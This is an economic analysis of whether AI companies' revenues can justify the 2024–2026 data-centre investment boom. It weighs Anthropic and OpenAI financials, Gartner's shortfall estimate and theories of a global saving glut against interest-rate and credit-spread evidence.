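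The headline loss for 2026 is far larger but much less informative. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, nearly all of it from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company owes a $1 billion note that converts into shares worth $1 billion, and the share price quadruples, the lender's claim is now worth $4 billion. The company records a $3 billion loss without paying out any money, and the investor records a matching gain. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the example of Amazon, which reported a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic stock. Existing shareholders do lose out, because they will own a smaller part of the company. But the charge grew because Anthropic became more valuable, and it has no bearing on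 whether customers cover the cost of computing.

Cash flow is a better guide to whether revenue justifies the spending. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, leaving about $3.45 billion of free cash flow after only $482 million of capital expenditure. Revenue per dollar of computing cost rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Customers have therefore paid for most of its spending so far.

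OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) adds that the adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, and that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, which is some improvement, but costs rose by about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue.

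Part of that cost is research for future models, which accountants deduct immediately although the company hopes to earn it back later. OpenAI could therefore make money on every request it serves and still report a large loss. This defence of the losses depends on how long each model stays competitive. If rivals match each new model within months, the developer has to repeat the research every year to keep its customers, and the spending is more like a recurring operating expense than an investment.

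Investors should also treat reported revenue with care. Landymore (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion below the figure it had given investors a month earlier. Four times its third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion. Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes it look larger beside companies that report net revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude and the cloud company keeps $20, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $80.

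### Setting income against the charge

The large cloud companies spent roughly $305 billion on AI in 2024 and 2025, counting only spending above their earlier baseline of about $150 billion a year. Under the worked example's assumptions, that investment must earn $63 billion a year after running costs, which requires $125 billion of annual revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI together made $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. The spending up to the end of 2025 is therefore arguably near break-even, even before counting other AI products and any improvement in advertising. However, this depends on margins like Anthropic's, and OpenAI has nothing left after its costs.

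Including the 2026 spending of about $635 billion raises the required revenue to about $385 billion a year, more than three and a half times what the two developers now collect. Much of the equipment it pays for has only just come into use or is still on order, so most of the boom's spending so far is based on expected returns.

Adding the cloud companies' revenue to Anthropic's and OpenAI's to fill the gap would count some money twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI pay the cloud companies for computing with some of the money they collect from customers.

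When a developer loses money, investors cover part of what it pays its suppliers. OpenAI's revenue covered only about 48% of its adjusted operating costs in the third quarter, so investors in effect supplied the other 52%. A cloud company that rents chips to OpenAI counts the payments as revenue from a customer, but for the industry as a whole, more than half of that money is new capital from investors.

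Amazon's results offer a partial check on the owners' side. Its cloud business earned $6.4 billion more operating profit in the third quarter than a year before, or about $26 billion at an annual rate. Depreciation has already been deducted from operating profit, so the profit only has to provide the required return. If the cloud business accounted for 65% of Amazon's capital expenditure all year, as it did in that quarter, the company spent about $137 billion on it over twelve months, and the extra profit equals 19% of that. This is a good result, but it overstates the return on AI because ordinary cloud services earned some of the profit, and equipment that Amazon has bought but not yet switched on adds nothing to depreciation.

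Order backlogs, such as Microsoft's $677 billion of contracted revenue, are evidence of expected returns, but they are only as reliable as the customers behind them. Anthropic alone has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, including $121.3 billion with Google's cloud. Its suppliers count what it owes as future sales, so the contracts are not independent evidence that both sides will prosper. The commitments total about thirteen times Anthropic's current annual revenue. The payments are spread over about two decades, but Anthropic cannot cancel a large part of them. Williams concludes that Anthropic's revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

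Shareholders have made a similar bet. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% left after the direct costs of serving customers. Reaching that revenue from the third-quarter rate would require growth of roughly 50% to 65% a year, far slower than the more than elevenfold growth of the past year. But Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and before its shares began trading in November, investors expected a valuation about twice as high as the one PitchBook tested.

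Some projects can cover their debt payments only if they earn close to what is expected. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta's Hyperion venture will have only $1.12 of cash for each dollar due on its debt, so a fall of about 11% in that cash would leave just enough to make the payments.

### Whether business customers gain

AI revenue can last only if customers get more value from the products than they pay for them. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to over 11,900. Companies rarely increase their spending ninefold on something useless, and buyers with doubts could have stopped after a trial.

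Still, customers' growing spending on AI does not show that they are earning a return on it. A manager may buy AI because competitors have it, or pay for experiments from a budget that does not yet have to show a profit. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, observed in its May spending forecast that organisations mostly choose small improvements over disruptive change, and that technology chiefs therefore struggle to prove the value of AI. This is an analyst's judgement and includes no accounts from customers. But it points to a problem, because small savings are easy to achieve but cannot support spending on this scale.

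Estimates for the whole economy have the same problem. Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who added up the tasks that AI could do more cheaply and predicted a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. He wrote in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long software tasks, so his list is probably too short. But newer estimates of this kind still imply far smaller gains than the spending does.

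Customers may also receive benefits that the owners of data centres do not. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and discounts. Lower prices raise customers' returns and reduce suppliers' returns, so AI can be very good for the economy even if the companies that built it earn less than their required return.

### Gartner's $4.9 trillion shortfall

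The best-known estimate of a revenue shortfall comes from an October press release by Gartner (2026). Gartner calculates that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital expenditure and financing and earn a 12% return on the capital. It expects at most $3.6 trillion to be available to them. Cooter (2026) notes in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* that the consultancy Bain reached a similar conclusion.

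In *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, Hong (2026) assumes that worldwide capital expenditure will total $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, approaching $2 trillion a year by the end. Hong also assumes that revenue from AI software, services and consumer products will reach $4.4 trillion, with no more than 30% going to the underlying infrastructure. These figures are consistent only if $4.4 trillion is the revenue for 2030 alone and the cumulative total is about $12 trillion.

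The result depends heavily on the 30% limit. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or 48% of its revenue. If infrastructure received 48% of all AI revenue, its owners would collect $5.8 trillion and the shortfall would drop to $2.7 trillion. That share is too high for an industry that includes consultants and ordinary software firms, which keep more of what they charge. But 30% may be too low if customers increasingly buy directly from developers. Gartner's categories also seem to leave out the value of AI in Meta's and Google's advertising, which earns money without anyone buying an AI product.

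The date also matters, because a chip bought in 2029 still has most of its life ahead of it at the end of 2030, and a building has nearly all of it. The annual capital charge handles this better because it counts only the years each asset has been in use. Suppose spending rises steadily from $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, which matches Gartner's total, and every asset enters use the year after its purchase. With the asset lives from the worked example and a 12% required return, the owners would need about $3.2 trillion after running costs by the end of 2030, or $6.4 trillion of revenue at a 50% margin. The gap would be $2.8 trillion with revenue of $3.6 trillion, instead of $4.9 trillion.

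Fairer timing therefore shrinks the shortfall, but closing it would also require infrastructure to take a larger share of revenue than Gartner allows. Gartner thinks the owners could reach a 12% return by the end of 2032 at the earliest. It also warns that they may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by 2030, recording in their accounts that the assets are worth less than they cost. That forecast applies only if spending continues at its current pace, and companies that saw such losses coming would presumably slow their spending first.

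### What the spending implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter take the spending as given and work out what the companies must believe, rather than forecasting revenue and asking whether it justifies the spending.

In the model, output depends on productivity, z, and capital, K. A company adds capital until the extra output from one more dollar just covers the required return, r, plus yearly wear and obsolescence, δ. In symbols, α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ, where α is capital's share of output, set at one third. If r and δ stay the same, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so a company that wants 2.7 times as much capital must believe that productivity has risen 2.7-fold.

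The estimate of how much the capital stock grows starts with the $155 billion the large cloud companies invested in 2022. If this only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the stock wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested $2,452 billion. Some of that replaces worn-out equipment and the rest enlarges the stock. If the stock grows to B times its original size, then 2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B), which gives B = 2.69.

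Nearly half of the $2,452 billion is estimated 2027 spending that no company has announced. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, B would be about 2.4.

The formula also shows roughly how much of the increase cheap capital could explain. Wachter and Wachter hold the required return constant at 15%. If it had fallen to 10%, companies would want 22% more capital even with no change in productivity, and the implied productivity gain would be 2.2 times instead of 2.7. The required return would have to be about minus 4% to explain the whole increase without any productivity gain. In this model, at least, surplus capital can enlarge the boom but cannot explain it without the belief that AI has become much more productive.

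Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Later investment ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | 441 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | 1,186 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | 3,192 |

The 50% figure was chosen to express the greatest possible uncertainty, so the probabilities in the table are not findings. In the moderate case, the companies are right about AI, but investment still falls well below its 2026 level because once they have enough capital, they only need to replace it. A fall in spending would therefore not show that the boom had been a mistake.

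The model assumes that managers are rational, which critics of the boom dispute. If managers have overestimated AI, the model will count their mistake as a large productivity gain. Wachter and Wachter accept this and say that they measure what managers believe has happened. They add that the spending could also be too low, if managers are cautious or prefer the status quo. The model is therefore circular as evidence that the spending is justified, but it is useful because it turns a spending plan into a testable prediction. The sector's yearly output should rise from $870 billion before the boom to about $2.34 trillion once the companies have adjusted, around the end of 2027. The sector includes much more than chatbots, but that increase of nearly $1.5 trillion is far larger than the $108 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI now take in a year.

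### Spending to keep up with rivals

A company can also have reason to build data centres that it expects to earn a poor return. Suppose two search companies are each deciding whether to build one. If both build, each loses $2 billion. If only one builds, it gains $5 billion and takes so many users that the other loses $10 billion. If neither builds, nothing changes. Each company does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and lose $2 billion each. Neither has misjudged the returns, but both would have been better off agreeing not to build.

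Executives have described their choice in similar terms. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly. Anthropic's plan depends on AI that speeds up its own research, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to build such AI.

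These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because an executive who expects excellent returns would also call underinvestment the greater danger. Building too little can mean missing out on profit as well as losing the market.

Competition can push total spending too high even when each company expects to profit. Will Sommer, a Gartner analyst, said of companies that want to supply everything from chips to applications, "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can’t all be" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). If five companies each plan for 40% of a market, they will build twice what it needs. To test how much of their result this could explain, Wachter and Wachter assumed that each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain still ranged from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle, so even a company that ignored its competitors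 would need to expect a large gain.

A company's response to a rival's cutback would distinguish its motives for spending better than anything its executives say. A company that trusts its own returns should keep building, or build more, because the rival has left customers unserved, while one that mainly fears falling behind can slow down. The current boom has not yet included a clear test. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026, but it did so because suppliers delivered late, so its rivals had no reason to think it had become less willing to invest.

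Contract terms also give some evidence of why companies are spending. Meta can leave Hyperion every four years. It might want that option because it wants capacity now in case it matters but doubts it will want it for twenty years. The option would be just as useful if Meta were sure of demand but unsure what kind of building future chips will need. CoreWeave's motive is easier to judge because it has no advertising business to protect, so it and its lenders must be counting on the data centres to make money.

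## Testing whether surplus savings drive the spending

CoreWeave's lenders may expect its data centres to be profitable and still offer easy terms, if they have more money than they can lend to good borrowers. Economists have argued for twenty years that savers around the world are in that position. These economists disagree about who saves too much, so their theories have different implications for AI.

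### Theories of excess saving

Bernanke (2005), in *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit*, argued that the United States was borrowing so heavily abroad mainly because of events in other countries. A country that invests more than it saves has to borrow the difference from foreigners, and its current account deficit measures that borrowing. The American deficit grew from 1.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1996 to 4.2% in 2000. Meanwhile, ageing rich countries were saving for retirement, oil exporters were earning more, and East Asian governments were building up dollar reserves after the financial crises of the 1990s. Developing countries went from borrowing $88 billion in 1996 to lending $205 billion in 2003.

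In Bernanke's account, the money first entered America through the stock market. Foreigners bought into the technology boom, share prices rose, companies invested more, and households felt rich enough to save less. After shares fell in 2000, companies wanted to invest less but savers still wanted to save. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) fell, and cheap mortgages fed a housing boom.

In 2013, Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived a 1930s theory called secular stagnation. He argued that desired saving had exceeded desired investment for so long that full employment might require a real interest rate below zero. One reason he gave was that leading technology companies held a lot of cash and needed little physical capital. AI has reversed this, and those companies now spend more than their operations bring in.

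Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas argue instead that the shortage is of safe assets, which hold their value during a crisis. Strong demand for these assets lowers the return on safe bonds but does not necessarily lower the return investors want from a risky business. If they are right, surplus savings do little directly to help finance a risky data centre, but anyone who can make its debt look safe stands to gain. Meta's guarantee made Hyperion's debt look safe, and Broadcom's did the same for most of the debt on Anthropic's chips.

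*The Saving Glut of the Rich*, by Mian, Straub and Sufi, found that the richest 1% of Americans had saved much more since the 1980s. Their extra saving mostly financed borrowing by other households and the government, and investment did not rise with it. More saving by the rich would therefore not lead to more data centres unless companies also had a reason to want them.

Companies also have surplus savings. Haver Analytics' *The Contest for Capital* (2026) describes how firms in advanced economies have invested less than their cash flow since the early 2000s and returned the rest to shareholders. This version of the surplus-savings explanation fits AI best, because the large cloud companies could redirect their own cash to AI without persuading a lender.

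Borio and Disyatat, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, rejected the whole approach in 2011 because a purchase requires finance, which is not the same as saving. When a bank lends to a data-centre builder, it creates a deposit in the builder's account without first collecting anyone's savings. The builder pays a chip maker, and the chip maker's unspent profit then counts as saving. Total saving equals total investment after every boom, whatever caused it, so the equality cannot show that savers started it. Borio and Disyatat blamed credit that expands too easily. They noted that much of the foreign money behind American mortgages before 2008 came through European banks, although Europe had no large surplus to lend.

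### The interest-rate test

Bernanke specified that "high desired saving" meant people would save a lot at any given interest rate. Nobody can observe desired saving directly, but changes in interest rates give a clue.

Suppose desired saving is a + s × r and desired investment is b − d × r, where r is the real interest rate, and the government borrows g. Saving has to cover investment and government borrowing, so r = (b + g − a) / (s + d). The table shows what happens if each percentage-point rise in r increases saving by $50 billion and reduces investment by $50 billion.

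| Change | Real interest rate | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Savers want to save $100bn more | −1 point | +$50bn |
| Companies want to invest $200bn more | +2 points | +$100bn |
| The government borrows $100bn more | +1 point | −$50bn |
| All of these together | +2 points | +$100bn |

More saving raises investment and lowers the interest rate, while better investment prospects raise both. If rates and investment rise together, demand for money has grown faster than supply, but extra saving may still have mattered. Without the extra saving in the last row, the rate would have risen by three points and investment by only $50 billion, so half of the extra investment depended on it.

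High real rates are strong evidence against the idea that cheap safe borrowing is driving a boom, but weak evidence against the idea that savers are driving it by bidding up share prices. Real rates were high in the late 1990s, when Bernanke thought foreign savings were already pouring into American shares. Caballero (2025), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, likewise expects rates to stay high early in an AI boom and fall only later.

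### Real interest rates since 2022

The best measure of the real rate is the yield on US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The table compares the ten-year yield on these bonds with the capital expenditure of the large cloud companies. Most of the yields come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis series. The 2026 yield comes from ALFRED's archive of that series, and the July 2025 yield comes from YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*.

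| Month | Ten-year real yield | Capital expenditure that year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1.36% | 155 |
| December 2023 | 1.84% | 150 |
| December 2024 | 2.09% | 226 |
| July 2025 | 2.06% | 381 |
| September 2026 | 2.64% | about 785 (forecast) |

The largest increase in the yield came before the AI boom. It rose from −0.69% in January 2022 to 1.52% in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve was raising rates in those months to bring down inflation, so the increase is weak evidence about saving or technology.

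The yield barely changed between the end of 2024 and May 2026, when it was 2.04%, although AI spending rose sharply. Extra saving may have met the extra demand, or AI spending may have been too small to affect the yield. China saves more than $8 trillion a year, which Haver Analytics puts at over a quarter of the world's saving, so the world total is around $30 trillion. The $155 billion increase in the companies' spending between 2024 and 2025 was about half a percent of that total.

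After May, the yield rose by 0.6 points in four months. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that expected inflation had stayed broadly steady, so this does not explain the rise. Investors blamed heavy bond sales by AI companies while governments were also borrowing. Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute described a "competition for capital". A Barclays strategist instead pointed to strong growth and the end of bond buying by central banks.

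Government borrowing is much larger than AI borrowing. The US federal deficit is about $1.9 trillion this year, or 6% of GDP, and the government borrows all of it, while the cloud companies still pay for most of their spending with cash from their operations. But the deficit was already above 5% of GDP in 2022. Since then, the companies' capital expenditure has risen from about 0.6% to 2.5% of American GDP, although some of the money went abroad. AI may therefore account for more of the change in demand for funds than its share of total borrowing suggests.

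Strategists at ING, a Dutch bank, attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They thought 70% of this effect came from expectations of faster productivity growth and 25% from AI companies' debt. If so, this debt caused only about 5% of the total rise. The split relies heavily on judgement, and ING has called the link between real rates and the technology boom "seemingly tenuous". Still, both parts of the AI effect come from higher demand for money rather than a flood of saving.

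Borrowing was still expensive in late November. The ordinary ten-year yield had fallen from a peak of 5.34% to 4.92%, and investors expected both the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank to raise rates in December, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026).

### The price of risk

A credit spread is the extra yearly interest a company pays to borrow, compared with its government. Surplus capital may show up as narrow spreads even when government yields are high, because savers who cannot find enough good investments accept less compensation for risk.

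Credit spreads are more favourable to the surplus-capital explanation. 杨宸 (2026) reports in *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高* that highly rated American companies paid a spread of 0.87 points in October, below the ten-year average of about 1.09. Lenders accepted an unusually small premium over government yields even as AI companies borrowed record sums. But the spread was only about a fifth of a point below average, while real government yields had risen by more than three points since January 2022. Even a spread of zero would not have offset that rise, so borrowing became more expensive overall.

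High government yields may also partly explain low spreads. An insurer that needs to earn 5.5% can now buy a bond that yields only 0.6 percentage points more than a government bond at 4.9%. When government bonds paid 1.5%, the same insurer had to take far more risk to earn as much.

By autumn 2026, AI companies were borrowing on worse terms than other companies, which wouldn't happen if AI attracted money because investors had nowhere better to put it. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) describes investors as cautious towards AI-related firms but bidding eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial companies. According to Goldman Sachs figures reported in 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), AI companies selling new bonds in early November offered about 0.18 percentage points more than their existing bonds paid, while other companies offered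 less than 0.07 points more.

This premium may reflect limits on what funds can hold rather than doubts about AI. Many funds limit how much they hold of any one company, and AI accounted for about $330 billion of the $501 billion that companies had raised in bond sales of over $10 billion each. A fund close to its limit asks for a premium even if it likes the borrower. Under either explanation, these investors had other uses for their money.

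The borrowers also acted as if money might run short. 杨宸 reports that Meta was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years and wanted to do so before rivals used up the available sources of funding. Goldman thought some companies were borrowing early for 2027 because they knew they might not always find buyers for their debt. A company with easy access to surplus savings would have less reason to hurry.

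### Which savers had a surplus

American households do not appear to be the source of the surplus savings. By official estimates, they saved a smaller share of their income in 2022, 2023 and 2024 than in 2019. The richest households may still have saved more, since lower saving by other households could have offset the increase in the national average.

The corporate record fits the theory better, at least at first. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, the large cloud companies' free cash flow fell by about $157 billion, from a large surplus to a small shortfall. These companies had supplied money to the rest of the economy through dividends, buybacks and bond purchases, but were now taking money from it. Haver Analytics finds the same change beginning more widely, with companies in Germany and France already spending more than they earn.

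The earlier surplus might have encouraged careless investment. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on bad ones instead of returning it to shareholders. The cloud companies cut dividends and buybacks sharply, as his argument would predict. But in 2023 they had plenty of cash and their capital expenditure still fell slightly, so spare cash alone did not set off the boom. The companies also needed something to invest in, which ChatGPT's success gave them.

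Foreigners also lent heavily to the United States, but the inflow did not surge as it had in the late 1990s. The current account deficit was roughly 3% to 4% of GDP a year from 2022 to 2024, and in April 2026 the International Monetary Fund expected the large imbalances between countries to remain more or less unchanged. A steady inflow cannot easily explain why AI spending more than doubled in a year, though it can help explain why America can finance so much.

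Foreign savings can support AI even if foreigners never buy an AI company's bonds. If a foreign central bank buys US government debt, American investors who would have held that debt can buy something else. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out that Bernanke thought the same foreign money would have gone into other American assets, and pushed real rates even lower, if there had been no federal deficit. The deficit is now 6% of GDP, so the government alone borrows more than the whole recent inflow.

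Money may also cross borders less easily than when Bernanke wrote. Haver Analytics' *Can Gov Deficits crowd out AI Capex?* (2025) compared saving and investment across countries in 1996, 2006 and 2023. If money moved freely, a country's investment would depend little on its own saving. The two were loosely related in 2006, but by 2023 they were more closely related than in 1996. A country that wants to invest much more may now have to pay foreigners a higher return or persuade its own people to save more.

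### High savers without an AI boom

China saves about 42% of its national income, roughly twice the rate of advanced economies, but its companies spend far less on AI than American companies do. This suggests that abundant saving is not enough to produce the biggest AI build-out. In February 2025, Alibaba announced a plan to invest about $53 billion in cloud computing and AI over three years, and it later said it would spend more. By comparison, Amazon's capital expenditure reached $78.7 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

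China is an unfair test, however, because American export rules have restricted its purchases of advanced AI chips since October 2022. A Chinese company might have the money and want to build but be unable to buy the chips. China also restricts taking money out of the country, which keeps Chinese savings at home.

Germany and Japan make a better comparison. Both have long saved more than they invest, and their companies can buy American chips. In 2005 Bernanke observed that neither had shared in the housing booms of other rich countries, even though their interest rates were very low. Neither has produced an AI build-out like America's. They lack a group of companies with huge cloud businesses, customers for AI and enough profit to start building before borrowing. These examples show that surplus savings are not sufficient, but they do not prove that saving is irrelevant, because savings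 can follow such companies across borders.

Some surplus savings have gone directly into American AI. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first investors in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced in January 2025. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought shares in Anthropic later that year. Both funds invest income from oil and gas, which Bernanke listed among the sources of excess saving.

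SoftBank is harder to fit into the theory. In 2025 it agreed to invest up to $30 billion more in OpenAI, and it raised cash for its AI plans by borrowing and by selling its Nvidia shares. Borio and Disyatat's account of elastic credit describes this better, because SoftBank was taking a large risk with borrowed money and past gains, rather than responding to Japanese households looking for somewhere to put their savings.

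Foreign investors have mattered more to AI developers than to the total amount of construction. SoftBank's $30 billion is less than 4% of what the large cloud companies expect to spend in 2026. But OpenAI was losing money, so it could not have borrowed that sum on ordinary terms. When an investor buys shares in such a company, the company can sign computing contracts, which help data-centre builders get loans.

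### Why cheap money matters less for chips

Even very low interest rates would only slightly reduce the annual cost of owning a chip. The table shows the annual capital charge on $100 million assets with different lifespans.

| Working life | Yearly charge at 10% ($m) | Yearly charge at 6% ($m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40.2 | 37.4 | −7% |
| 5 years | 26.4 | 23.7 | −10% |
| 20 years | 11.7 | 8.7 | −26% |
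| 50 years | 10.1 | 6.3 | −37% |

Most of the cost of using a five-year chip is repaying its purchase price, while for a dam or railway tunnel that lasts fifty years, most of the cost is the investors' return. If surplus savings were driving the spending, one would therefore expect it to favour houses, power lines and other long-lived assets, as it did after 2000. But about two thirds of the cost of a typical AI data centre is short-lived computing equipment.

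An extra year of working life lowers a chip's annual charge more than the whole four-point fall in the required return does. At a 10% required return, the annual charge is 13% lower for a chip that lasts six years instead of five. A company that wrongly expects its chips to last an extra year can therefore make a bigger mistake than one that borrows too cheaply.

The same arithmetic explains why higher interest rates have not stopped the boom. If the required return had risen from 6% to 9.3%, in line with real yields since January 2022, the charge on a five-year chip would have risen only about 9%. That increase would matter little to a company that expects its AI revenue to double.

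### Share prices, risk and access to credit

The charge formula assumes that a company can get funding and only has to decide whether it is worth the cost. Surplus capital can also raise investment by making shares more valuable or by changing which companies can get funding.

A company can pay for chips by selling new shares. If investors value it at 20 times its yearly profit, existing shareholders give up a claim to about $50 million of that profit to raise $1 billion. At 40 times profit, they give up $25 million. High share prices can therefore make expansion cheap even while bond yields are rising. Bernanke argued that surplus savings worked through share prices in this way in the late 1990s, and the argument applies especially to AI developers, which have raised much of their money from shareholders. But share prices also rise when investors expect more profit, so a high price alone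 does not show that they have accepted a lower return.

Investors' appetite for risk can change too. If a pension fund has promised its members 7% a year and safe bonds pay 2%, it may buy shares in private companies or lend to start-ups to make up the difference. It has less need to when government bonds pay nearly 5%. Investors have clearly been willing to take risks on AI, but the usual reason, poor returns on safe assets, was much weaker in 2026 than in 2021.

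Access to credit can matter more than the interest rate. A lender unsure which borrowers will repay may turn some away instead of charging more, because a very high rate attracts mainly those who expect to default. When lenders relax this restriction, a company can go from no data centres to several, even though the market interest rate has not moved. Anthropic's chip deal may be an example, although in that case the access to credit came from Broadcom's guarantee.

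Lenders have not relaxed their limits for everyone. The riskiest rated companies were paying more than 12 percentage points above government yields in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026), but spreads for strong borrowers had risen by only 0.11 points as American share prices fell nearly 10%. If investors were desperate to place surplus money, weak companies in ordinary industries should have found it easy to borrow. Weak AI companies appear to have got credit because lenders believed in AI or in the guarantor.

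### How bond yields move when new models appear

Long-term interest rates reflect investors' beliefs about the distant future, so they might also show whether AI progress itself changes the balance of saving and investment. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

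Bond yields fell around the AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release date, perhaps because some outsiders had already seen the models. Yields should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer, because they have less reason to save and companies have more reason to invest. They should also rise if people fear that AI will kill them, because people who don't expect to be alive have no reason to save.

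Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain this by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that falls as large as those from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For a window twice as long, the figure was 13%, which most economists would not consider statistically significant.

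Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to be good news about progress. Chance would produce falls that large less than 1% of the time in the short window and 4% in the long one. The pattern held when they removed any single release or controlled for economic news.

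PIMCO also found that long-term yields tended to fall around AI model releases. Its sample covered 43 release days, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Over the whole period since January 2023, its measure of future real rates rose by about one percentage point, so the increase came on other days.

A saving glut is one possible cause. In Caballero's version, AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it. Good news about AI would then raise expected saving and lower yields. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which developers keep to themselves and charge for, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This hints at Caballero's mechanism, because closed models plausibly concentrate profit among fewer and richer owners.

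Other causes fit as well. Investors might expect AI to slow the growth of consumption. Andrews and Farboodi calculate with a simple model that, for this to be the cause, the average release would have to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which is a lot for one product launch. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. If that were the main reason, insurance against a US government default should get cheaper around releases, but its price mostly did not move unusually.

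Nvidia's share price did not respond consistently either, which is odd if the releases carried important news about AI. At least one recent episode also went the other way. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that bad news about AI pulled the ten-year yield down by 0.09 percentage points on 15 October 2026, although inflation data the same day should have pushed it up. Under the interest-rate test, yields should fall when investors expect less investment. A single day cannot overturn the evidence from 30 releases, but it is a reason to doubt that AI progress always moves yields in the same direction.

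The study is therefore good evidence that investors take AI seriously, but it is poor evidence that surplus savings paid for data centres, because beliefs about who will save in the 2030s don't show where this year's money came from. A yield 0.1 percentage points lower also reduces the annual charge on a five-year chip by only about a quarter of a percent.

### Level, timing and terms

Surplus capital directly supports only a limited part of current spending. After paying their shareholders, the large cloud companies needed outside money or reserves for about 12% of their capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026. Investors also covered about $11 billion of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter, or $44 billion a year at that rate. That is equal to about 6% of the cloud companies' yearly capital expenditure, although OpenAI doesn't spend all of it on computing. Together, these sources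 come to somewhat less than a fifth of the cloud companies' capital expenditure.

That is a rough figure for how much would be at risk if outside finance disappeared. It would be too high as an estimate of surplus capital, because many investors would still have lent at a higher rate, but it leaves out CoreWeave and similar firms, which rely much more on outside money. It also assumes that shareholders will keep letting the companies spend their profits on data centres.

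The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that surplus savings drive AI spending. Borrowing was cheapest from August 2020 to December 2021, when real yields were close to −1% most of the time. AI spending took off in 2024, when real yields were near 2%. The companies sold the most bonds in 2026, when their own cash ran short, even though yields were rising further.

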